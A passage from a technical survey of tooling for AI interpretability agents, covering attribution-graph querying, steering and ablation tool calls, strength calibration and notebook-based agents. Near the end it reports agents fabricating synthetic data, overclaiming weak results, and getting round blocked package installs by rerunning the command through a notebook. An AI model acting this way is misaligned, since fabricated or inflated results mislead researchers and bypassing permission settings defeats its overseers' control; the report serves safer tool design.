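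An edge estimates what happens in the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features in the original model. The graph's influence scores ranked the effects on later features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in both models, the results grew further apart with each layer. An agent should treat a path as a hypothesis and test it with an intervention, especially if the path is long.

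### circuit-tracer

Anthropic (2025) released the method as an open-source library in May 2025. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in detail in *circuit-tracer*. It needs a target model, a set of transcoders for that model, and a prompt. Its `attribute` function returns a `Graph` object that contains the matrix of direct effects between nodes. A user can save the raw graph as a `.pt` file, or prune it and write the files for a browser interface.

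The library's package page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists the following command-line defaults.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `max_n_logits` | 10 | The most output tokens the graph can include |
| `desired_logit_prob` | 0.95 | The total probability those tokens should cover, if fewer than ten are enough |
| `max_feature_nodes` | 7,500 | The most feature nodes |
| `node_threshold` | 0.8 | The proportion of influence to keep when pruning nodes |
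| `edge_threshold` | 0.98 | The proportion to keep when pruning edges |

At the maximum of 7,500 features, the raw matrix has more than 56 million entries for features alone, so an agent cannot read it directly. By default, the graph explains all the likely next tokens together. To find out why the model predicted "Austin" rather than "Dallas", an agent can instead request a graph for the difference between the two tokens' scores.

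The library works with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B, and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Gemma-3 requires a second backend, described on PyPI as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

In May 2026, PyPI listed version 0.5.0 of the package. The release came from a fork under the GitHub account Caerii, but the page's citation points to the decoderesearch repository. Anyone reproducing an agent's graphs should therefore record the package's source as well as its version. They should also record the pruning settings, since Hanna and colleagues' example code uses an edge threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.98.

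The library can also change a feature's activation and rerun the model, so an agent can build a graph and test it in the same program. In Gemma-2-2B's graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". A matching prompt about Oakland activated California features. When the researchers multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, the model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This supports the two-step explanation that the model first identifies the state and then its capital.

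### Letting the agent query the graph

An agent can either receive a digest of the graph, in which another program has already grouped and labelled the features, or query the graph, usually working back from the output. People can already do something like querying in circuit-tracer's browser interface, where clicking a node displays its strongest inputs and outputs and the feature's top activations. An agent would need tool calls that return equivalent information.

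| Call | What the agent supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | A node and a number n | Sorts the edges into the node and returns the top n with their signs |
| Strongest outputs | A node and a number n | Does the same for the edges out of it |
| Filter | A range of layers or a token position | Returns the matching nodes, sorted by influence on the output |
| Merge | A list of nodes and a name | Adds up their edges and treats them as one node |
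| Label | A feature | Fetches its description and top activations |

The first four calls need only the saved matrix and the list of nodes, so they can run without the target model. Labels come from a feature database.

As an invented example, take a graph with 1,000 nodes in order from input to output, and an edge from each node to every later one. It has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 edges. If the agent starts at the output and follows the five strongest inputs of each node for four steps, it receives

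5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 edges

or about 0.16% of the total. If the tool accepts one node at a time, the agent has to make 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls. If the tool accepts a list of nodes, four calls are enough. At 20 tokens per edge, the replies would take up 15,600 tokens, compared with about 10 million for the full list. The count assumes that the five-input lists never overlap. In a real graph many would, so the agent would make fewer calls and see fewer distinct edges.

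This search uses most of its budget on weak paths. If each of the five inputs provides 10% of its target's input, the 625 paths after four steps together carry 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the influence on the output. A sixth input to the output node with a 9% share would carry more than all 625 paths combined, but the agent would never see it.

Showing only a node's largest inputs can also miss a group of small ones. If a node gets 8% of its input from each of five unrelated features and 2% from each of 30 Texas features, the five largest inputs include nothing about Texas, although Texas features supply 60% of the total. Merging the Texas features would reveal this, but the agent has to find them first, which it could do by filtering for features at the token "Dallas" and fetching their labels.

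A search limited to a fixed number of steps can also stop before it reaches the input. In a graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" built with per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. A four-step search could end partway along this path. With cross-layer transcoders, the repeated features collapsed into features at the first layer.

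Ameisen and colleagues handle long prompts by expanding the nodes that currently have the most influence on the output, rather than a fixed number per node. A query tool could do the same by returning the inputs of the 50 most influential nodes that the agent has not yet expanded. The agent would then see the 9% input before the paths that carry 0.01% each.

Agents already search large graphs in other fields. *GraphMind* (2026) describes an agent that explores a graph of operational workflows with up to tens of thousands of nodes. For each query, the agent writes a search text and chooses a node type, and an exclusion rule directs later searches to other parts of the graph. A similar rule could stop an agent from repeatedly retrieving the same prominent features from an attribution graph. But an interpretability agent also has to find out what the features mean, whereas the nodes in a workflow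 graph already have meanings.

### Giving the agent a digested graph

A digest reduces the graph to a few labelled supernodes, which are groups of nodes that play a similar role. The agent can read the digest in one reply, but has to rely on someone else's grouping. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the initial D matters for the acronym. A different question about the same features could require separating them. Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering features automatically, by their directions and by their connections, but found that no single method covered all the groupings they needed.

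Annotating a graph fully by hand takes one to two researcher-hours, according to Patel and colleagues. Three groups have recently tried to automate it, each using different evidence about what a feature does.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to new prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts that vary them. Fixed rules then classify each feature by whether it fires on one specific word, on several related words, diffusely across the text, or just before a word it seems to promote. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

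For example, one feature fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for that word. On the new prompts it also fires on "as" and "the", and the word "capital" comes soon after each of these positions. The rules therefore label it as a feature that promotes "capital". Because every label comes from a written rule, a researcher can check why a feature was put in a group.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by running 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They turned down the features for one entity, such as Texas, turned up those for another, such as California, and checked whether the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer. One control used the same number of random features from the same layers but outside the concept groups. The other used the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence but chosen without regard to their labels.

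| Task | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly identify something that influence alone does not. The comparison with influential features is more informative than the one with random features, since random features from outside the concept groups would be unlikely to change the answer in the right direction. However, Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of the input, intermediate and answer groups worked, and they searched for a better strength when the default failed. Features that directly promote "Sacramento" could therefore produce a success even if the pipeline had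 misidentified the intermediate step. An agent that relies on the digest to explain the model's reasoning needs the intermediate group to be right.

On the Dallas graph, the pipeline grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while human annotators had grouped 21 features into five. The automatic version has higher completeness (0.83 against 0.70) and replacement (0.53 against 0.30), as expected with so many more features. In swaps between Texas and the other 49 states, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38. The difference is too small to favour either, and the pipeline supplied the groups for the other 49 states in both cases.

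Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the text around where a feature fires often doesn't contain enough evidence to explain it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained individual neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. Their pipeline, which they also ran on neurons, instead gives each unit an attribution profile that records how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each likely output token.

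To compare two neurons, ADAG measures the similarity a of their input profiles and the similarity c of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and combines them:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the result is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if both their causes and their effects are similar. The pipeline averages these scores over many prompts, then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

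This mostly avoids grouping neurons that have opposing effects. With 16 groups on questions about state capitals, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. When an agent merges such pairs into a supernode, their effects partly cancel and the supernode can look unimportant. However, the groups were not well separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so other ways to divide the neurons might be about as good.

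One language model then describes each group, and a second tries to predict the group's profile from the description. On eight groups from the capitals task, automatic descriptions predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as human ones did (average correlation 0.774 for automatic, 0.779 for human), and they did better than human ones on the outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The automatic method has an advantage here, because Arora and colleagues generate several automatic descriptions and keep the one that scores best on this same test. For the group that promotes "Austin", the human description was much better at predicting the inputs.

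Patel and colleagues use the simplest method of the three. They give GPT-5 mini five top-activating texts for each feature, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and ask for a description. The same model then

1. reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and groups them,
2. assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, adding new groups if necessary,
3. merges equivalent groups, removes irrelevant ones and corrects misplaced features.

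This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained suitable features that the pipeline did not group, and in the third it contained none. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

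Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline with human annotations of 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a supernode and tried to pick out its one member from ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for supernodes made by humans, 80.8% when the pipeline grouped only the top 50 features, and 93.4% when it grouped the whole graph. The other nine features came from those left ungrouped. Once the whole graph is grouped, these are probably the least relevant features, which are easy to rule out. The test also favours methods that group features by their descriptions, because it uses descriptions too. When the model had to recognise texts that activate the supernode, it scored 81.8% for the human supernodes and 81.7% for the top-50 ones.

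GPT-5 mini does not receive a feature's layer, its position in the prompt, or its connections to other features. It could therefore merge a Texas feature at the word "Dallas" with one at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This would hide the fact that information moved from one position to the other, and an agent that received only the digest could not discover it.

The pipeline does worse on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the final digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact. A digest that labelled all these features "numbers" would hide the two paths.

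Cheap digests make it possible to look through many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, which at five cents each would cost about $50, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate how interesting they were. They reviewed the ten with the highest ratings and considered two worth reporting. In one, the sentence described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests it had already planned to name a river. GPT-5.4 selected graphs for people to read, but it did not query the graphs or run experiments.

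### Does an agent do better with queries or a digest?

No published study appears to have compared the two, or tested an agent that explores an attribution graph through queries. The closest work gives an agent a circuit (the parts of a model that carry out a task) and asks it to explain each part. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as one that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The circuits contain 163 attention heads and MLPs in total. Because the programs are known, researchers can check the agent's explanations without relying on published findings that it might have memorised.

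The agent, HYVE, examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, up to three per component. It then assigns each component one of five roles, describes the component's function, and infers what task the whole circuit performs.

| Model running HYVE | Correct roles | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code calls without errors |
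|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Khan and colleagues also tested each model without the observation stage and without validation. Sonnet 4.6 identified 75% of the tasks with the full workflow, 57% without observation and 65% without validation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 83%, 73% and 69%. The other two models' scores changed by at most four points, or about three circuits out of 84, so those changes may be noise.

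Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same model and information but no prescribed workflow. It identified the task as often as HYVE did, 76.7% of the time, but was less accurate about the individual components. It ran an intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observations in 12, and in the other four inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent with an attribution graph could take a similar shortcut, since the prompt and the answer are often enough to guess that a Texas feature is involved. A fair comparison of queries and digests would therefore have to score the path the agent reports and whether it tested that path, as well as its final answer.

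Results on small transformers may not carry over to larger models. When Khan and colleagues used HYVE on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks in the small transformers, explained one. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. The agent also received the list of components in every test, and the small circuits had about two components on average, so it never had to search a graph with hundreds of nodes for the relevant ones.

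## Steering, ablation and patching as tool calls

Once an agent has found a promising feature or a path through an attribution graph, it can test the finding by intervening on the target model. Several kinds of intervention are possible, and they can give opposite results for the same feature.

### What each intervention does

Let h be the activation at one layer and token, d a feature's direction, f how strongly the feature fires there, and o a component's output at the same token. A bar marks an average over a reference set of texts.

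| Intervention | What the model uses instead | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αd | What adding more of this direction does to the output |
| Clamping to c | h + (c − f)d | What the model does when the feature has exactly the strength c |
| Zero ablation | h − fd, or 0 for a component | Whether the model needs the contribution at all |
| Mean ablation | h + (f̄ − f)d, or ō for a component | Whether the model needs the part that is specific to this prompt |
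| Activation patching | o′, the output on a second prompt | Whether the difference between the two prompts passes through this component |

Suppose a feature fires at 30 on the token "Dallas" and nowhere else. Steering with α = 20 raises it to 50 on "Dallas" and to 20 on every other token. Clamping it to 20 sets it to 20 everywhere, so an agent that meant to amplify the feature would weaken it on the one token where it was active. A negative α suppresses a feature, as *Qwen-Scope* (2026) notes, but it differs from ablation because it subtracts the same amount from every token, including those where the feature was inactive.

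Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching can give different results for the same component. In an invented example, a component outputs 9 on a prompt about Paris, 11 on one about Rome, and 10 on average. Later layers answer "French" when the output is below 10 and "Italian" when it is above 10, but produce nonsense when it is near zero. On the Paris prompt, zero ablation therefore produces nonsense, mean ablation favors neither answer, and a patch from the Rome prompt changes the answer to "Italian". A patch from another prompt about Paris leaves the answer unchanged. An agent that ran only the zero ablation could wrongly report that the component keeps the text fluent.

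A tool's name does not always match the intervention it performs. NeuronScope, a small open-source MCP server for tracing components, has a tool called `patch` that performs zero ablation and accepts no second prompt. An agent that assumes the usual meaning of "patching" could misreport the result. The tool can also zero the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. It has no argument for token position, so it presumably zeroes every position. If so, no information about the prompt gets past that layer, and the agent learns almost nothing from the dramatic change in output.

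### What the call has to specify

An SAE feature belongs to one layer, so its identifier determines where to intervene. Intervening with a direction computed from pairs of texts also requires choosing a layer, because such a direction exists at every layer.

The call also needs token positions. Tan and colleagues' evaluator steers at every position, while circuit-tracer interventions each specify one. For patching, the positions in the two prompts have to correspond, which is easy to get wrong if one prompt has "Rome" where the other has "New York". Haklay and colleagues give their agent a tool for identifying positions, which is especially useful when the agent writes its own prompts.

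Another setting controls whether later layers respond to the change. Suppose a feature directly raises the score for "Austin" by 2 but also activates a later feature that lowers it by 1.5. The agent sees an increase of 2 if the tool freezes the later feature, but only 0.5 if the tool lets it recompute. The frozen result is right for checking an edge in an attribution graph, while the recomputed result shows what the model would do. Hanna and colleagues let later layers recompute by default and offer more restricted modes.

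Tools that steer the same SAE feature may change the activation differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) encodes the whole activation with the SAE, changes one feature, and decodes the result. This discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the model's output can change even at a steering strength of zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds the feature's direction to the original activation, which avoids this problem.

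### Why the same strength means different things

A raw α means little unless the agent knows the feature's scale. The table shows three invented features, all steered with α = 40.

| Feature | Highest activation on ordinary text | Length of direction | Distance the activation moves | Strength relative to the feature's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 times |
| B | 100 | 1 | 40 | 0.4 times |
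| C | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 4 times |

Setting α = 40 pushes A far beyond anything the model normally encounters but gives B an ordinary value. An agent that compared them at this setting might conclude that B has no effect when it had barely tested B.

Some tools therefore express strength as a multiple of a reference value, but they use different reference values. Wang and colleagues use a scale for the feature itself, such as its maximum activation. Arad and colleagues use the activation of the most active feature on the prompt. If feature A's scale is 10 and the most active feature has an activation of 80, a factor of 1 adds 10 to feature A under Wang and colleagues' definition and 80 under Arad and colleagues'.

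Rescaling doesn't remove the need to test several strengths, because features also differ in how the rest of the model responds to them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) steers with a feature labelled as references to coffee's effects on health. Steering works well at a factor of 5, gives unexpected results at 6 and breaks the output at 8. Tan and colleagues use strengths from 45 to 240 for their reference features in a single target model.

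The same problem arises when an agent compares models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) steers differently trained variants of a model and uses a coherence grader to set the steering strength for each. These strengths often differed. In an informal check, using the lowest strength for every variant tended to reduce the high scores, while using the highest did not raise the low ones. A single strength could therefore hide a real difference between the variants.

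### What the reply should contain

The tool's reply needs to include the unmodified output, produced with the same prompt and sampling settings. Otherwise the agent cannot tell whether a mention of hair in a story came from steering or would have appeared anyway.

An intervention also needs a control for the size of the change, since any large enough change to the activations will alter the text. Tan and colleagues' evaluator steers with one random vector per feature, matched in length and applied at the same strength. A tool could average the results from several random vectors to reduce the influence of an unusual one. The equivalent control for ablating a group of features is to ablate another group of the same size, as Birardi and Paulo did in their swaps.

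The change in logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token, can reveal effects that don't appear in the text. If the probability of "Austin" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will usually still write "Austin". Text better shows effects that build up over many tokens, such as a gradual change of subject. A tool that returns only logit changes or only text will miss some effects, and results on single-token answers may not hold for longer ones. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to predict from activations whether steering would succeed on an individual example. Their predictions worked on multiple-choice questions for behaviours with well-separated activations, but were unreliable for free text.

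Finally, the tool's reply should warn the agent when the steered text has broken down. In an example from Arad and colleagues, steering with a feature that promotes the word "hair" makes the model describe a girl whose hair is a mess at a good strength, but write "hair" over and over at a higher one. A tool that counted related words would score the second output higher. In Tan and colleagues' real estate task, Kimi K3 chose a feature that evoked listings more strongly than a narrower alternative, but 52.5% of the outputs steered with it were degenerate, compared with 32.5% for the alternative. The benchmark's steering score does not penalize degenerate outputs.

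Other evaluations combine the ratings. AxBench, a public benchmark of steering methods, has a judge rate the concept's presence, compliance with the instruction, and fluency from 0 to 2, then takes the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.86, compared with an ordinary average of 1.17, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. This is sensible for a leaderboard but gives an agent too little information. A score of zero could mean that the strength was too low to evoke the concept, in which case the agent should raise it, or so high that it destroyed the text, in which case the agent should lower it. *Retrieval is Enough* uses the same kind of score and reports that HARP's directions average 0.78 for the concept but only 0.20 overall. The tool should therefore return all three ratings.

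### Setting the strength and layer automatically

The usual way to choose a steering strength is a grid search, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). A program tries a fixed set of strengths and keeps the one whose outputs a person or language model rates highest.

Tan and colleagues' five-prompt calibration starts with strengths between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference feature's strength. If none of them keeps all five outputs intact, it tests lower strengths, down to a sixteenth of the reference. When two strengths evoke the concept equally well, it uses the smaller.

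An agent investigating an unknown feature couldn't copy this exactly because it would have no reference strength, but it could start from multiples of the feature's maximum activation. Five prompts are also a weak safeguard, since a strength that breaks one output in five would still pass all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

A limit on KL divergence avoids the need for a judge. This quantity measures how far the steered model's next-token probabilities P_α have moved from the original probabilities P:

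KL = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / P_α(t))

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) adapts an earlier method of this kind. It chooses from a fixed set of strengths, using the largest one that keeps the divergence under a threshold.

Suppose the original model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8 and "Dallas" 0.2. A strength of 20 makes them equally likely, with a divergence of 0.19, and a strength of 40 swaps the two probabilities, with a divergence of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool selects 20 and the agent never sees the answer change. The threshold also cannot distinguish broken text from a successful switch into Portuguese, since both change the probabilities a lot. It is more useful on unrelated prompts, where the intervention should have no effect.

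Strength is sometimes not the only setting to search. Hundia and colleagues steer with a difference in means, the average activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. Trying five strengths at each of 22 layers takes 110 steered runs per behaviour. To shorten the search, they measure how well each layer separates the two sets of texts. They project the activations onto the steering direction and calculate

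d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

where m and v are the mean and variance of each set. The activations are already available from building the direction, so this requires no further runs of the model.

Steering at the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's gain on multiple-choice questions across five behaviours and three models. This took 15 runs instead of 110. Using only the top layer took five runs and recovered 83%. For free text, the top three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

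Some of the layer choices were poor, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering at the best layer raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.96, but the top three layers by d′ reached only 0.76. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layers scored 0.82, compared with 0.86 without steering. A tool could use d′ to decide which layers to try first, provided it still reports the unsteered result.

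### Choosing a feature to steer

Activating texts are a poor guide to what a feature does when the agent steers with it. Arad and colleagues tested this on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two scores. The input score is the proportion of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among its 20 promoted tokens. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes a promoted token more likely. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature amplified by a factor of 10, and for the highest-ranked promoted token the tool calculates

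P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank among possible outputs, p its probability, and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus its value without steering. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so for any token near the top the score is practically its probability.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature at layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no effect until the strength was high, when the model repeated "school". The "hair" feature, at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. An agent looking for a way to make the model write about hair could easily pass over this feature after reading its activating texts.

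Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and counted how many promoted tokens appeared in each steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 with the strictest threshold, while removing random features made no significant difference. This test favours the output score because both depend on the same promoted tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because a judge rates whether the text expresses the concept.

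| Method on Gemma-2-9B-IT | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting instead of steering | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench reported. Their filter raised the score by less over their own unfiltered run, by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed, and an agent interested in one of those concepts would still need a feature for it.

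Later studies agree that common selection methods miss good steering features, though their evidence is less direct. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and measured both how well a language model could explain each SAE's features and how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. Because the study compared whole SAEs, it cannot show how the features within one SAE differ.

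They also propose selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by an average of 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Some of the gain may come from another part of their procedure, which steers with several groups of features and keeps the best group for each SAE.

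In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied steering with 100 features at once. They kept the 50 that best separated positive from negative examples and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100. With that many draws, a few would probably do better by chance, but the result shows that the ranking isn't optimal. Adding features with similar directions helped, usually by a few percentage points or less.

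A tool that ranks candidate features should therefore take the agent's purpose as an input. To detect a concept, it can rank features by activation. For steering, it can retrieve candidates by activation, compute each one's output score by amplifying it once on a neutral prompt, and run full tests only on the most promising. The output score needs a single forward pass per feature, whereas Wang and colleagues' evaluation needs at least 35 generated texts, because it tests six strengths on five instructions and then the best strength on five more.

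The tool should show the output score and keep low-scoring features in the list. Arad and colleagues found scores near zero in the first half of the network. Yet both Portuguese features from Tan and colleagues' benchmark are at layer 9 of 42 and steer very well. If these two features have scores typical of that depth, a strict filter would have removed them.

### Which settings agents choose today

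Agents mostly choose where to intervene, and a program sets the strength. Haklay and colleagues' agent chooses the token positions and prompt pairs for patching, which has no strength to set. Tan and colleagues' evaluator sets the strength. Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, has more freedom because it writes its interventions as code.

*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* gives its agents a shared Python environment and an optional steering test. By default, the test doesn't affect how the system ranks explanations. The system finds candidate features by how well their activations separate groups of prompts, so a user who asks it for a feature to steer with would have to request the steering test explicitly. None of these studies compares steering strengths chosen by an agent with those chosen by a calibration program.

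## Fixed tools or a programmable notebook

A designer can give an agent these interventions as fixed tools or through a programmable notebook. Fixed tools are a short list of named calls, each for one kind of experiment. A programmable notebook is a live code session where the agent writes its own experiments in Python, usually with a library that gives access to the target model's internals.

TransformerLens and nnsight are two common libraries of this kind. TransformerLens loads a model in a uniform layout, with named points where code can read or change activations. Version 3.6.0 supports 249 models and aliases, according to NeuronScope's documentation. nnsight wraps the original PyTorch model, so it covers far more models, but the agent has to know how each model arranges its activations. *nnterp* (2025) adds a consistent interface on top of nnsight and keeps the exact HuggingFace versions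 of the models.

Fixed calls tend to use fewer resources than code, and they are easier to review afterwards and harder to misuse. Writing code lets the agent run experiments the designer did not foresee and filter results before reading them.

### One task in both designs

Suppose an agent wants to find the attention head that matters most when GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo". With NeuronScope, it can start with one call that has this text as its prompt:

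`trace(model="gpt2", prompt="...", top_k=5)`

The reply ranks heads by direct logit attribution, which is how much each head's output directly adds to the score for "Tokyo". Glama's directory page for the tool, *NeuronScope MCP Server*, gives the result.

| Layer | Head | Direct contribution to "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 4.07 |
| 8 | 11 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 7 | −1.48 |
| 8 | 10 | −1.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.14 |

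Head 8 in layer 9 ranks first, but the ranking ignores a head's effects through later layers. To check head 8, the agent might call `patch` on the attention output of layer 9. This removes all 12 heads in the layer, so a large effect would not show that head 8 was responsible. The right call is `circuit`, which ablates heads one at a time. However, `circuit` tests only the components with the highest direct attribution, so it may never test an early-layer head that matters because later heads use its output.

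The agent's context window receives the descriptions of the four tools, about 1,000 words in total, and a short JSON reply for each call.

In a notebook, the agent can ablate all 144 heads in one go:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
prompt = "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is"
tokyo = model.to_single_token(" Tokyo")
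base = model(prompt)[0, -1, tokyo].item()

drops = []
for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):
        def zero(z, hook, head=head):
            z[:, :, head] = 0
            return z
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(
            prompt, fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z", zero)])
        drops.append((base - logits[0, -1, tokyo].item(), layer, head))
print(sorted(drops, reverse=True)[:5])
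```

This ranks every head by its effect on the answer, including effects through later layers. Only the code and five rows of results enter the context window. If the agent instead printed every head's attention weights, it would receive 144 × 13 × 13 = 24,336 numbers.

Some mistakes in this code would raise no error. If the agent wrote `z[:, head]` instead of `z[:, :, head]`, the program would zero a token position across all the heads in the layer. The prompt has 13 positions and each layer has 12 heads, so every index would be valid and the agent would get a plausible but meaningless ranking. TransformerLens also adds a start token, which shifts every position by one. An agent that did not account for this could read the prediction after "Japan" instead of the one after "is".

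With nnsight, the agent itself would have to find the head. HuggingFace's GPT-2 stores the outputs of a layer's heads side by side in a vector of 768 numbers, so head 8 occupies columns 512 to 575. A slice in the wrong place would ablate a different head, again without raising an error.

### Goodfire's notebook server

Goodfire's *Scribe* connects a general-purpose coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI) to a running Jupyter session. The agent sends code through an MCP tool, and the server returns the text, errors and images it produces. The server also saves all the code and output in a notebook with a timestamp and a name the agent chose.

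The notebook session keeps its variables between calls, so the agent loads a large model once. According to Goodfire, agents that write scripts instead may spend several minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error and have to start again. They also tended to leave behind many near-duplicate files.

Goodfire describes four experiments that went well. In one, the agent received example code for loading Evo 2, a model of DNA, along with an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and had to "find interesting SAE features". It found a feature for ribosomal RNA already reported in the Evo 2 preprint. In the other three, it found a direction in a vision transformer's weights that could be pruned to reduce memorisation, steered an image generator with the difference between smiling and frowning faces, and located neurons that GPT-2 uses to produce the digits of pi.

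The failures mostly came from too much optimism. Agents made up synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment, described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", and accepted 100% accuracy that came from a mistake in the code. Goodfire's remedy is a second model that reviews the work afterwards or while the agent is running.

An agent can also use a notebook to get around its permissions. Goodfire saw agents try to install packages from the command line, get blocked by their settings, and then run the same command through the notebook. The server therefore needs a sandbox or its own security checks.

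Along with the server, Goodfire released a set of interpretability tasks drawn from several papers. The tasks include circuit discovery, finding neurons that recur across separately trained models, and analysing linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Goodfire does not consider them formal benchmarks and published no scores, so its claim that agents are far more effective with a notebook rests on its own experience.

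Khan and colleagues' results suggest that agents can write reliable code without a live session. HYVE ran each piece of code in a fresh process that kept no variables, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's code calls rarely failed. But HYVE's target models were tiny and already loaded, so a live session would have saved little time.

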